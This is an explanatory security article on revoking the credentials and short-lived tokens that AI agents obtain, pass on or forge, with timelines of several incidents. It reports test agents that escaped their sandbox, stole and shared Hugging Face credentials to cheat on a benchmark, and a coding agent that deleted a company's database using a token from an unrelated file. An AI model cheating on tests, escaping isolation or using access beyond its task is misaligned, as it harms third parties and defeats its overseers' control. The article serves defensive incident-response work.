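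Datadog Security Labs reports that an outside blueprint's credentials don't appear in the tenants that use it, so the subsidiary's administrators could not have found the new secret by looking at the blueprint. They could disable their own agent, but only the parent company could delete the secret. Datadog recommends that a company recreate an outside blueprint in its own tenant where possible, so that it controls the credentials.

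A publisher that disables a shared blueprint may interrupt other companies' work. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that Microsoft now tells administrators to select "Disable in all tenants" and warns that agents in other tenants may fail.

For a wider emergency, Microsoft offers policies that block all agents in a tenant from getting new tokens. Blocking every agent requires three policies, because an agent can sign in as itself, use its own user account, or act for a signed-in user. Entradiff notes that a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't cover the last case. Microsoft's instructions create each policy in report-only mode, which shows what the policy would block without blocking it, so an administrator has to switch on enforcement afterward.

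Deleting a blueprint is a poor emergency measure. According to Microsoft, Entra ID removes the blueprint's agents in a background process that may start hours or days later. Once that process has run, a company that wants the agents back has to restore each one separately. The deletions also appear in the audit log under an application called "Delete Agent Identities Task" with no application ID, which an investigator could easily mistake for the work of an intruder.

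### Secrets in public code

Attackers now use AI agents to find application credentials. Several groups have used ARTEX, which Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes as an AI-powered framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications inside the affected organizations.

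Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the sign-ins began on October 28, 2026. They came from a single network address and used application credentials that were still valid. In one case, the attackers stole credentials and copied data from Key Vaults and storage accounts. They also abused the victim's Azure AI services.

A company in this position should delete the exposed secret, but any credentials the attackers took from its vaults or added themselves would still work. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) described another case, in which a group abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments after an attack involving ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. A company can therefore face this problem even if its own developers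 never published a secret.

### Checking for added credentials

After any such incident, the company should list every credential added since the earliest possible compromise. If a secret was exposed in public code, the list should start from the day someone published it, even if the first suspicious sign-in came months later. For an intrusion like Storm-2949's, it should start from the first takeover of an employee's account.

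The check has four steps:

1. Stop further additions. The company disables the affected identity, or removes the right to add credentials from every account the intruder may control. Otherwise, the intruder could add a new secret while the company is still making its list.
2. List all secrets, certificates and trust links on both the app registration and the service principal, with the date of each. For agents in Entra Agent ID, this means the credentials on the blueprint.
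3. Compare the list with the audit log. Datadog Security Labs gives the relevant entry as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management", which Entra ID uses for both ordinary applications and blueprints. The log may also show credentials that someone added and later deleted.
4. Ask the person responsible for each credential to confirm it, and delete any that nobody can explain.

A credential's name and expiry date are poor evidence that it is legitimate, because whoever creates it can choose both. In the staged attack, Datadog Security Labs named the intruder's credential "Blueprint Secret" and set it to expire in August 2027. Sign-in logs show only credentials that someone has used, so checking them instead of the list of credentials could miss a spare secret that an intruder may keep unused for months. If the audit log doesn't go back far enough, the safest course is to replace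 every credential on the identity.

The company should also look for new identities, since an intruder with enough access can create an account instead of adding a secret to an existing one. Google Cloud tells customers who have revoked a compromised credential to check for unexpected resources, including service accounts, among those the credential could have reached. Microsoft suggests that investigators check whether the compromised account has gained unauthorized roles. An intruder who has given an old, trusted account more permissions may not need a new credential.

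## Temporary tokens that agents obtain, pass on or issue

A company can check every secret and certificate on the support agent's service principal and still miss the 15-minute tokens that the agent has given its helpers. Identity systems don't usually list these tokens with the secrets, and an agent can make some kinds without contacting the issuer. Disabling the service principal prevents new sign-ins, but whether it also stops these tokens from working depends on how the agent made them and how each service checks them.

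### How one token produces another

Suppose the support manager asks the agent to look up one customer's orders using her own access rights, and the agent passes the job to a helper. The manager's token may let her read and change every order, so the helper should get a narrower one. OAuth's method for this is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define as follows:

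1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the manager, and usually an actor token, which represents whoever will use the new token. It can also name the service and the permissions it wants.
2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this actor may act for the manager. The manager's token may contain a field called "may_act" that names a permitted actor.
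3. The server returns a new token, usually a short-lived one. In one of the standard's examples, the new token works for 60 seconds at a single backend service.

The support agent first obtains a token of its own this way, and then exchanges that token for one that names the helper. The helper's token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "order-database",
  "sub": "manager",
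  "act": {
    "sub": "order-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "exp": 1796120100
}
```

This is an on-behalf-of token. The first "sub" field gives the subject, the person whose rights the helper is using. The "act" field gives the actor, the helper, and the "act" field nested inside it records that the support agent acted before the helper. The token can only be used to read from the order database, and it expires at 10:15 on December 1, 2026, which the last field gives in seconds since 1970.

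When a program assumes a role on AWS, it can attach a session policy that further restricts the temporary credentials. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a program that obtains such credentials so that agents never hold permanent ones, and gives the example of a session that can only add an inbound rule to one firewall. The paper puts the shortest session AWS allows at 15 minutes. If someone revokes the approval before the broker requests the credentials, the broker doesn't request them. Once AWS has issued them, they work for the rest of the session unless an operator blocks it.

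### What is lost when an agent reuses the user's token

The support agent could give the helper the manager's token. This is easy to build, but the order database couldn't distinguish the helper from the manager. If the helper changed the wrong order, the log would show the change as the manager's. The company couldn't cut off the helper without also ending her session, and it couldn't apply stricter rules to agents, such as a ban on bulk exports. The helper would also have all the manager's rights when it needed only one.

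Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and their standard allows it. If the agent's software sends a subject token but no actor token, the server can return a narrower token that still names only the manager. The narrower token limits the damage, but the log still won't identify the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, argues that on-behalf-of tokens should replace impersonation because they identify both the user and the agent.

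Services also have to agree on how to read the actor field. According to the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. A company that relies on the field to find an agent's requests should therefore check that each of its services records it.

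### Why revoking the parent may not revoke the children

Revoking a token doesn't necessarily end the tokens obtained by exchanging it. Jones and colleagues write that an exchange is a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the original token and the new one. Renewing the original doesn't extend the new one either. A server may pass a revocation on to the new token, but the standard leaves this to each product.

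Revoking the parent should stop the server from issuing more children from it, because the server has to validate any token it receives for exchange. Existing children, however, may work until they expire. The server can also issue a refresh token with the child, for work that has to continue after the original credential is no longer valid. The standard describes this as unusual, but an operator should look for such refresh tokens early, because they may extend the child's access for months after the parent stops working.

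The nested actor field in the helper's token names the support agent, but under the standard, a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the company disables the support agent at 10:05, an order database that follows this rule will still accept the helper's token. The field is more useful in a later investigation, for finding every request that began with the support agent.

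*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a child token's lifetime may never exceed its parent's. The rule has to compare the tokens' expiry times rather than their durations to work as intended. Otherwise, a one-hour parent that expires at 11:00 could be used at 10:59 to issue a 15-minute child, which would work until 11:14. Even with that comparison, the rule covers only normal expiry. If the parent expires at 11:00, a child that expires at 10:15 complies with the rule, but revoking the parent at 10:05 doesn't change the expiry time written in the child.

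### Asking the issuer or narrowing tokens offline

With token exchange, the authorization server takes part in every delegation. It can refuse a request, record which parent token produced which child token, and let services check whether a child token is still valid. The disadvantages are that each delegation takes longer and that agents can't delegate while the server is down.

South contrasts this with Macaroons and Biscuits, two token formats that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. With a Macaroon, the support agent adds a restriction such as "only customer 4417" and computes a new signature from the old one and the added text. It gives the helper the restricted token but keeps the old signature. The helper can add restrictions in the same way but can't remove any, because that would require the old signature. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that uses Macaroons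 to limit agents' permissions.

This is fast, and it works between companies that share no identity system. However, the issuer may never learn that the child token exists. South writes that if a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation to a chain of offline tokens that other agents may already have narrowed and passed on, and calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". It is hardest when the chain crosses company boundaries. If the support agent delegates a parcel search to a delivery firm's agent, which delegates part of it to a warehouse's agent, the support company may not know which services to notify.

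A narrowed token still carries the original token's identifier, so a service could refuse the original and every token narrowed from it by blocking that one identifier. But the service first has to be notified of the revocation, because the token's signature and expiry time don't show it. *Provable Authority* (2026) would require either a live check of the credential's status or a recent signed statement of it. The proposal sets a maximum age for each statement, based partly on the risk of the transaction, so a service might accept an hour-old statement for a parcel lookup but require a fresh one for a refund.

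Another approach requires the parent agent to prove at regular intervals that it is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such system, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which the children's credentials lapse when these proofs stop. If the parent is revoked, the credentials of all its descendants therefore lapse within a bounded time, provided the system's assumptions about timing and keys hold. This would probably also stop legitimate child agents whenever the parent lost its connection.

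### Do short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary?

If every token expired within minutes, a company might not need to revoke any of them. Short expiry is attractive for long chains because it requires no message to anyone, so it works offline and across company boundaries. It also stops stolen tokens from working when nobody has noticed the theft.

Suppose the helper receives a 15-minute token at 10:00 and makes 5 calls a minute. It can make at most 75 calls before the token expires. If the company discovers at 10:05 that the helper is misbehaving but can't revoke the token, the helper can make another 50 calls by 10:15. That may be acceptable if each call reads the status of one parcel, but much less so if each call cancels an order.

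Renewal is the larger problem. If the support agent gives the helper a new token whenever the old one expires, the helper can make 300 calls an hour, or 2,400 in an eight-hour night. The 15-minute lifetime doesn't limit this total, and neither does revoking only the helper's current token, because the support agent can issue another one a second later.

The company therefore has to stop the parent, and the children can then continue only until their short-lived tokens expire. If the company stops the support agent at 10:05, the helper's last token still allows up to 50 calls. If 20 helpers had all received new tokens just before 10:05, they could make 1,500 calls between them. A faster agent, making 500 calls a minute, could make 7,500 with a single new 15-minute token.

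Short token lifetimes can replace revocation for a low-risk child, but they make it more important to revoke the credential the parent uses for renewal. That credential may be a refresh token, a client secret or a certificate, and it usually lasts much longer than 15 minutes.

### Limits on the number of uses

South suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, to limit the possible harm even if a revocation arrives late. If the helper's token allowed only 20 calls, the helper would need a new one every four minutes at its normal pace. If it suddenly made 500 calls a minute, it would use up the token in under three seconds, and the server would refuse to renew the token once the company had revoked the helper's access.

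*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares time limits with use limits. With a time limit, the number of unauthorized operations after a revocation can reach the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. With a limit of *n* uses, it can't exceed *n* per credential, however fast the agent works. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, tested this in a simulation that measures time in units called ticks. The table shows the average number of unauthorized operations in two of the scenarios.

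| Method | One agent making 100 calls per tick | Ten slower agents with delegation three levels deep |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Checking with the issuer at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Sending the revocation to agents immediately | 500 | 14.9 |
| Limit on uses | 50 | 32.3 |

In the first scenario, the token lasted 60 ticks and the use limit was 50, so the results follow directly from the formulas. They confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real services. In the second scenario, the use limit did slightly worse than expiry alone because it was set at 60, which was too high for agents that worked so slowly. The support company could make the same mistake by giving the helper a limit of 100 calls, since at 5 calls a minute its token would expire after 75 calls.

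A lower use limit means more frequent renewals. Parakhin calculates that if each renewal takes as long as one operation, the overhead is 2% for a limit of 50 uses and 10% for a limit of 10. Parakhin recommends use limits rather than time limits for agents that make more than about 10 calls a second.

The enforcement point has to count how many times a token is used. In the simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining uses and asks for renewal when it has none left, but a thief with a copy of a bearer token would ignore that count. If three services accept the same token and count separately, a limit of 20 uses allows 60 in total.

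A use limit restricts how many calls can be made with a token, but not how much harm each call does. Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. A single call that exports the whole customer list may be worse than a thousand parcel lookups, so the company also has to restrict which calls the token allows.

### Helpers that two parties have authorized

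So far each helper has had one parent, but Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can also branch and merge. Suppose the company's billing agent and support agent use the same order helper, which relies on an address checker. If the company withdraws the support agent's delegation and cuts off every descendant, it stops the helper and the address checker, and therefore the billing agent's work too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes the same objection to cutting off all descendants, and adds that doing so can still miss work already handed to another system, such as a queued message.

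Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule: an agent keeps its access as long as one valid path of delegations still connects it to a trusted starting point. They treat the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from one agent to another. Revoking the edge *e* in the graph *G* should end the access of exactly these agents:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

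Here reach(*G*) means all agents on a path from a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "except". The system lists the reachable agents, deletes the withdrawn delegation, lists them again, and cuts off any agent missing from the second list. If the company withdraws only the support agent's delegation, the order helper and the address checker are on both lists, so they continue to work for the billing agent.

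The system has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the company withdraws the support agent's and the billing agent's delegations at the same moment, the helper has no path left. But a system that considers each withdrawal separately will find a surviving path both times and cut off nobody. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs. Considering each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. This matters most after an incident, when an operator is likely to revoke many delegations at once.

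The rule also requires a record of who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organization revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export should go ahead if the agent has an independent grant and fail if it depended entirely on the manager's. The two cases can look identical before the revocation if the system records only what each agent may currently do.

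To test VERA on agent software, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. The researchers then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation and compared VERA with simpler methods:

- In 320 of these withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, and cutting off every descendant stopped it in all 320.
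- In 880 withdrawals, the correct answer included agents in another organization. A method that searched only the first organization's agents missed some of them every time.
- Cutting off every descendant gave exactly the right answer in 35.7% of withdrawals. Searching only the first organization gave it in 49.0%.

These results show that the two simpler methods fail in opposite ways. They are weaker evidence of how often these failures would happen in practice, because Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves and the 20 repetitions were nearly identical. Their survey of 28 public LangGraph applications suggests that shared components are common, since 31 of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted contained a component with more than one parent.

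VERA lets a service verify the result of a revocation without asking a central server. Each delegation has a digital signature, and each organization also signs a complete list of the delegations its agents have accepted, so nobody can make an agent that still has authority appear revoked by hiding a valid chain of delegations. Checking this evidence took about half a second for 2,000 agents, and a service does it once per revocation rather than on every call.

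The system determines whose access should end, but something else has to tell the services. Its rule also assumes that either parent's approval is enough. If company policy requires both the support and billing agents to approve a refund, the helper should lose that right as soon as one of them withdraws. If the helper itself has been taken over, the company should disable it even if a path survives, and accept the interruption to billing.

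### When someone steals the signing key

All of these methods rely on the issuer being the only one who can make valid tokens. Someone who steals the issuer's private signing key can sign a token with any subject, actor, permissions and expiry time, and services will accept it. Agents made their own valid tokens in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

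Revoking tokens one by one doesn't help against a thief who can forge them, because the thief can immediately make another. The issuer may also have no record of the forged tokens and so be unable to list them. Introspection helps only if the authorization server compares each token with a record of those it issued. A server that checks only the signature and expiry time will report a forged token as active. Use limits also fail if the thief can give each new token a fresh allowance.

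In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo, of the US standards agency NIST, explains that attacks using a stolen signing key are much harder to detect and handle because the forged tokens look legitimate. The security company LevelBlue cites Storm-0558, a hacking group that forged Microsoft tokens in 2023, and warns that one compromised key can let attackers forge tokens for any user in an organization. It adds that some identity providers fail to retire old keys or to check which issuer and service a token names. A stolen key may therefore work where it was not meant to.

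If a signing key is stolen, the issuer has to replace it and make every service stop trusting it. A planned rotation need not disrupt anyone. The issuer publishes a new public key beside the old one, signs new tokens with the new private key, and withdraws the old public key after the last old token has expired. After a theft, the issuer can't wait for the old tokens to expire, because the thief can keep signing tokens for as long as services accept the old key.

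Withdrawing the old key immediately also invalidates every genuine token signed with it. If the company's identity system uses one key for 40 agents and 600 employees, all 640 need new tokens, even if the thief impersonated only the support agent. Programs with a working client secret or refresh token can often get replacements automatically. Other agents may stop in the middle of a task until a person signs in again. Services that keep copies of public keys will continue to accept forgeries until they discard the old one.

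A provider may also have to ask its customers to help. After the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had revoked and rotated the affected credentials and begun a wider precautionary rotation of its secrets. It also advised users to rotate their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A user with one token can do this in a few minutes, but a company that has put tokens in dozens of programs has to find each one, as it would with a leaked API key.

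Issuers can prepare by making key replacement routine. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft guide for US federal agencies and cloud providers, recommends stronger key management. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares the draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and separately recommends automatic rotation of signing keys and a way to revoke specific tokens. An issuer needs both, since revoking a single token is far less disruptive than replacing the key when the key is safe. Using different signing keys for different groups of agents would also help, because replacing one key would interrupt only the group whose tokens it signed.

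## Why agents have usually acted before a credential is flagged

A company can't start replacing a stolen signing key or revoking an ordinary token until a person or system flags it as compromised or misused. By then an agent has usually done part of its work, and sometimes all of it. In one of the ARTEX intrusions that Microsoft described in November 2026, an attacker's agent was taking data from the victim's Key Vault five minutes after it began searching GitHub for secrets, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and replacing leaked secrets, sponsored the article.

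Few security teams would have read an alert within those five minutes, even if a system had raised one. Some of the delay comes from how detection works, and the rest from how companies decide how to respond to an alert.

### Why the requests look normal

A request made with a stolen, working credential passes all of the enforcement point's checks. If someone copies the support agent's email key and sends 40 fraudulent invoices, the email service records 40 authorized requests from a known account. The agent may send several hundred replies through the same account that day. None of these requests fails, so there is no error to investigate.

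Failed requests are one of the few clues that a credential should be flagged, and an agent may not leave many. In the ARTEX case, a batch of requests to the Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the same secrets by using the correct version. A developer's half-finished script can produce the same pattern of failures followed by success.

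Even destructive requests can come from an account authorized to make them. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) relays Microsoft's report of an 18-hour intrusion in which attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted. Companies also delete storage for ordinary reasons, so a single deletion by an authorized service principal is weak evidence of an attack.

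Monitoring systems compare requests with past behavior, such as the usual network address, hours and volume. This works well for a payroll program that does the same few things every night, but less well for an agent, because the model chooses different tool calls for each task. If a support agent normally reads 200 order records a day and reads 2,000 on a Monday, a thief may have its credential, or more customers may be asking about their orders because a snowstorm delayed their parcels.

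### Flags that depend on use

A stolen credential is identical to the original, so most flags come only after someone has misused it, when a system detects unusual requests, a customer complains, or a bill is too high. OpenCode's users found unexpected charges after someone had already spent their money, and Cloudflare learned on August 23, 2025, about data that an attacker had copied on August 17.

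Scanning can flag a credential before anyone misuses it. Besides GitHub's own scans, GitGuardian searches public code and emails the person who published a secret. It sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Attackers search the same code, but they don't always find a secret before the scanners do. The five minutes in the ARTEX case were counted from the start of the agent's search, and the secret may have been public for much longer. But scanning doesn't help when an agent reads a credential directly from a running server.

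A company can also plant decoys, which are fake credentials that no legitimate program uses. Any attempt to use one is a reliable flag and does no harm. SANS, which trains security staff, recommends decoys against agents because agents can't easily tell them from valid credentials. An agent that tests every string it finds will probably try a decoy eventually, but it may have used several real credentials by then.

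### When an agent misuses its own access

Alarms for stolen credentials respond to signs of a new holder, such as a sign-in from another country or an unfamiliar program. If an agent misuses its own access, the holder hasn't changed. When the support agent deletes case notes, for example, the requests come from its usual server with its usual token, so the company may find out only when an employee looks for a missing note.

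A credential that an agent finds on its owner's systems can cause the same problem. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder wrote that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

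According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched the company's code for a way to do so and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. A single API call then took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS and its customers spent about 30 hours dealing with the results.

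The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24 and describes the token as broadly scoped. Railway received a valid token for an operation the token allowed, so it had no reason to suspect theft. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to flag and revoke the token.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the database, but it restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions. For an action like this, a delay is more useful than faster revocation because it gives people time to notice the mistake before it becomes permanent.

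### Tokens that expire before anyone looks

Suppose a helper gets a 15-minute token at 10:00 and copies customer records until the token expires at 10:15. An analyst who opens the alert at 11:00 has nothing to revoke, and if she is busy she may close the alert for that reason. But the support agent can still issue new tokens, so she needs to flag the credential it uses to issue them.

Short-lived tokens can also hide the volume of activity. If the helper makes 75 calls with each token, an alert that triggers after 100 calls with one token will never trigger, because the count restarts with each new token, every 15 minutes. The monitoring system has to count calls by agent or by parent credential.

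In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents stole a signing key and used it to make their own short-lived tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A search for stolen credentials that still worked could have missed these tokens.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing two models, one of them an unreleased research model, with ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

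The agents used software flaws to leave the test environment and then run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They collected credentials throughout. The table traces those credentials and is based mostly on the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent found 14 valid access tokens of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents |
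| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server disclosed its settings, including credentials, to an agent |
| July 11, 05:04 | Agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials with one another |
| July 11, 20:18 | Agents took a key to Hugging Face's private company network |
| July 12, 16:18 | Agents took more credentials, including some for production databases and dozens of outside services |
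| July 13, 14:14 | The last recorded action took place, after Hugging Face had cut off network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI reported Hugging Face credentials that it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them |

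Anyone who opened the dataset could see the 14 user tokens. Since the dataset was on Hugging Face's own site, a scan of public files could have found the tokens before the agents did. The agent that found them checked that the accounts had permission to change files, then posted the tokens where other agents could read them.

The agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board on Artifactory, an internal server that OpenAI had set up to supply software packages. Agents in later test runs could read each discovery there. On July 11, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials only 26 minutes after the server's disclosure. Anyone trying to work out which agent had a given credential would have had to assume that many did.

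The agents continued for another 57 hours after the production credentials appeared on the board. Much of what they did in that time depended on valid credentials that had more rights than necessary. According to noze, one stolen system credential gave them administrator rights over several groups of servers at 22:43 on July 11. Someone had mistakenly assigned the credential's account to an administrators' group, so the servers treated the agents' requests as legitimate.

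OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion through a revocation. On July 17, it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating the alert about their own systems, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them in response to its own intrusion, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail of the story.

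A credential's history can therefore be useful evidence even after the credential stops working. If Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials it rotated and why, the two companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

### Warnings in separate systems

Both companies had warnings before July 20. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a scan of the company's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. ExploitGym tests hacking skills, so signs of hacking may have seemed unremarkable.

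On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, so OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again, by another route, on July 8. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the importance of the message board.

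OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the June 27 decision and the July 19 response therefore depends largely on OpenAI.

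Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, noze reports, but the company didn't raise their priority or combine them in time. SANS adds that the early probes looked uncertain and each fell below the threshold for escalation. An odd file read on one server and a new sign-in on another are both everyday events. They deserve a closer look if they involve the same identity within ten minutes, but an analyst who sees only one system can't know that they do.

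Hugging Face had written on July 16 that its AI-assisted detection found the compromise by correlating such signals. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That would place the detection on about July 11, a Saturday. The agents carried out 5,022 of their recorded actions over the next two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

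OpenAI's alert on July 19 also came on a weekend. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI storage service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors agents' written reasoning and tool calls. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because an agent may write about its plan before it uses a credential. Such monitoring would then be one of the few ways to flag a credential before an agent misuses it.

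But OpenAI made this estimate after the fact, when it knew what to look for. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the staff who received the June 27 alert investigated it and let the run continue. OpenAI has therefore changed the default so that its teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Hugging Face couldn't have used this kind of monitoring, because it had no access to the reasoning of another company's agents.

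### Why owners hesitate to revoke

Even after someone has flagged a credential, its owner may leave it working for years. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for credentials and checks, where it can, whether they still work. It retested the ones it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026.

Of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2023, 66% still worked, compared with 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. This suggests that owners usually revoke a leaked secret fairly soon or not at all. The comparison is only a rough guide, however, because the secrets from each year may differ in other ways.

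GitGuardian has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells detection and replacement tools, and its report ends with offers of a free trial and a demonstration. The basic measurement is still fairly hard to exaggerate, because a credential either works or it doesn't. The danger is easier to overstate, because GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are low-impact, such as tokens for test systems, and the retest doesn't show how many of the others anyone misused.

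The retest doesn't show why owners failed to act either. GitGuardian says they fear an outage. In *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article it wrote in The Hacker News, the company says a security engineer can see that a credential works and is dangerous, but not which services will fail without it. The developers who know are busy with other work, and when an alert gives only a file name and a type of secret, they have to start their own investigation.

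Data from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack supports part of this explanation. The attackers used malicious software packages to collect secrets from developers' computers and automated build systems. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 of these machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Some of these copies were probably leftovers that no program needed, but an owner would have to check them all to be sure.

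Many teams also delay some of the most serious cases by dealing first with secrets that a scanner has confirmed as valid. An unconfirmed secret can still be dangerous, because scanners can't test every type. GitGuardian found that 46% of the secrets it rated critical had no automatic test, often because they were private keys or a company's own custom tokens, though the exact percentage depends on how GitGuardian rates secrets.

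The issuer of a credential can revoke it even if the owner doesn't respond. In 2025, GitGuardian and Google studied leaked private keys, including some that belonged to valid website certificates. They sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, and all the affected certificates were revoked. Revocation is easier for an issuer because it doesn't have to work out which of the owner's programs will break, and the resulting outage mostly affects the owner. Cloudflare has the same advantage when it automatically revokes tokens found in public code.

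GitGuardian advises owners to follow the usual rotation order and revoke the old secret last, which makes sense when nobody seems to have misused it. If an agent is already using it, the owner needs some idea of what the agent could do while the secret is being replaced.

### Estimating the actions before the cut-off

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

actions before the cut-off = rate × (time to flag + time to decide + time to spread)

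The rate is how many actions the agent takes per minute. The time to flag runs from the first misuse until a person or system flags the credential. The time to decide runs from the flag until someone orders the revocation, and the time to spread is how long the order takes to reach every enforcement point.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions over the whole incident, which the company later reconstructed from logs with the help of an AI model. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions. Averaged over the day, that gives a realistic rate of about 5.3 actions a minute.

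| Total time from first misuse to cut-off | Actions at 5.3 a minute |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 27 |
| 30 minutes | About 160 |
| 1 hour | About 320 |
| 1 day | 7,677 |

Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 20 to flag the credential, 8 to decide and 2 to spread the revocation. Halving the time to flag would prevent about 53 actions, compared with about 5 for halving the time to spread. A company with these delays should therefore work on faster flagging first.

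If a company follows GitGuardian's advice and takes a day to replace a credential before revoking it, the decision is by far the longest part. At this rate, the agents could take another 7,677 actions while the company updated its programs. OpenAI's new targets are to notify staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity if staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Even if OpenAI met both targets, agents could still take about 320 actions in that hour.

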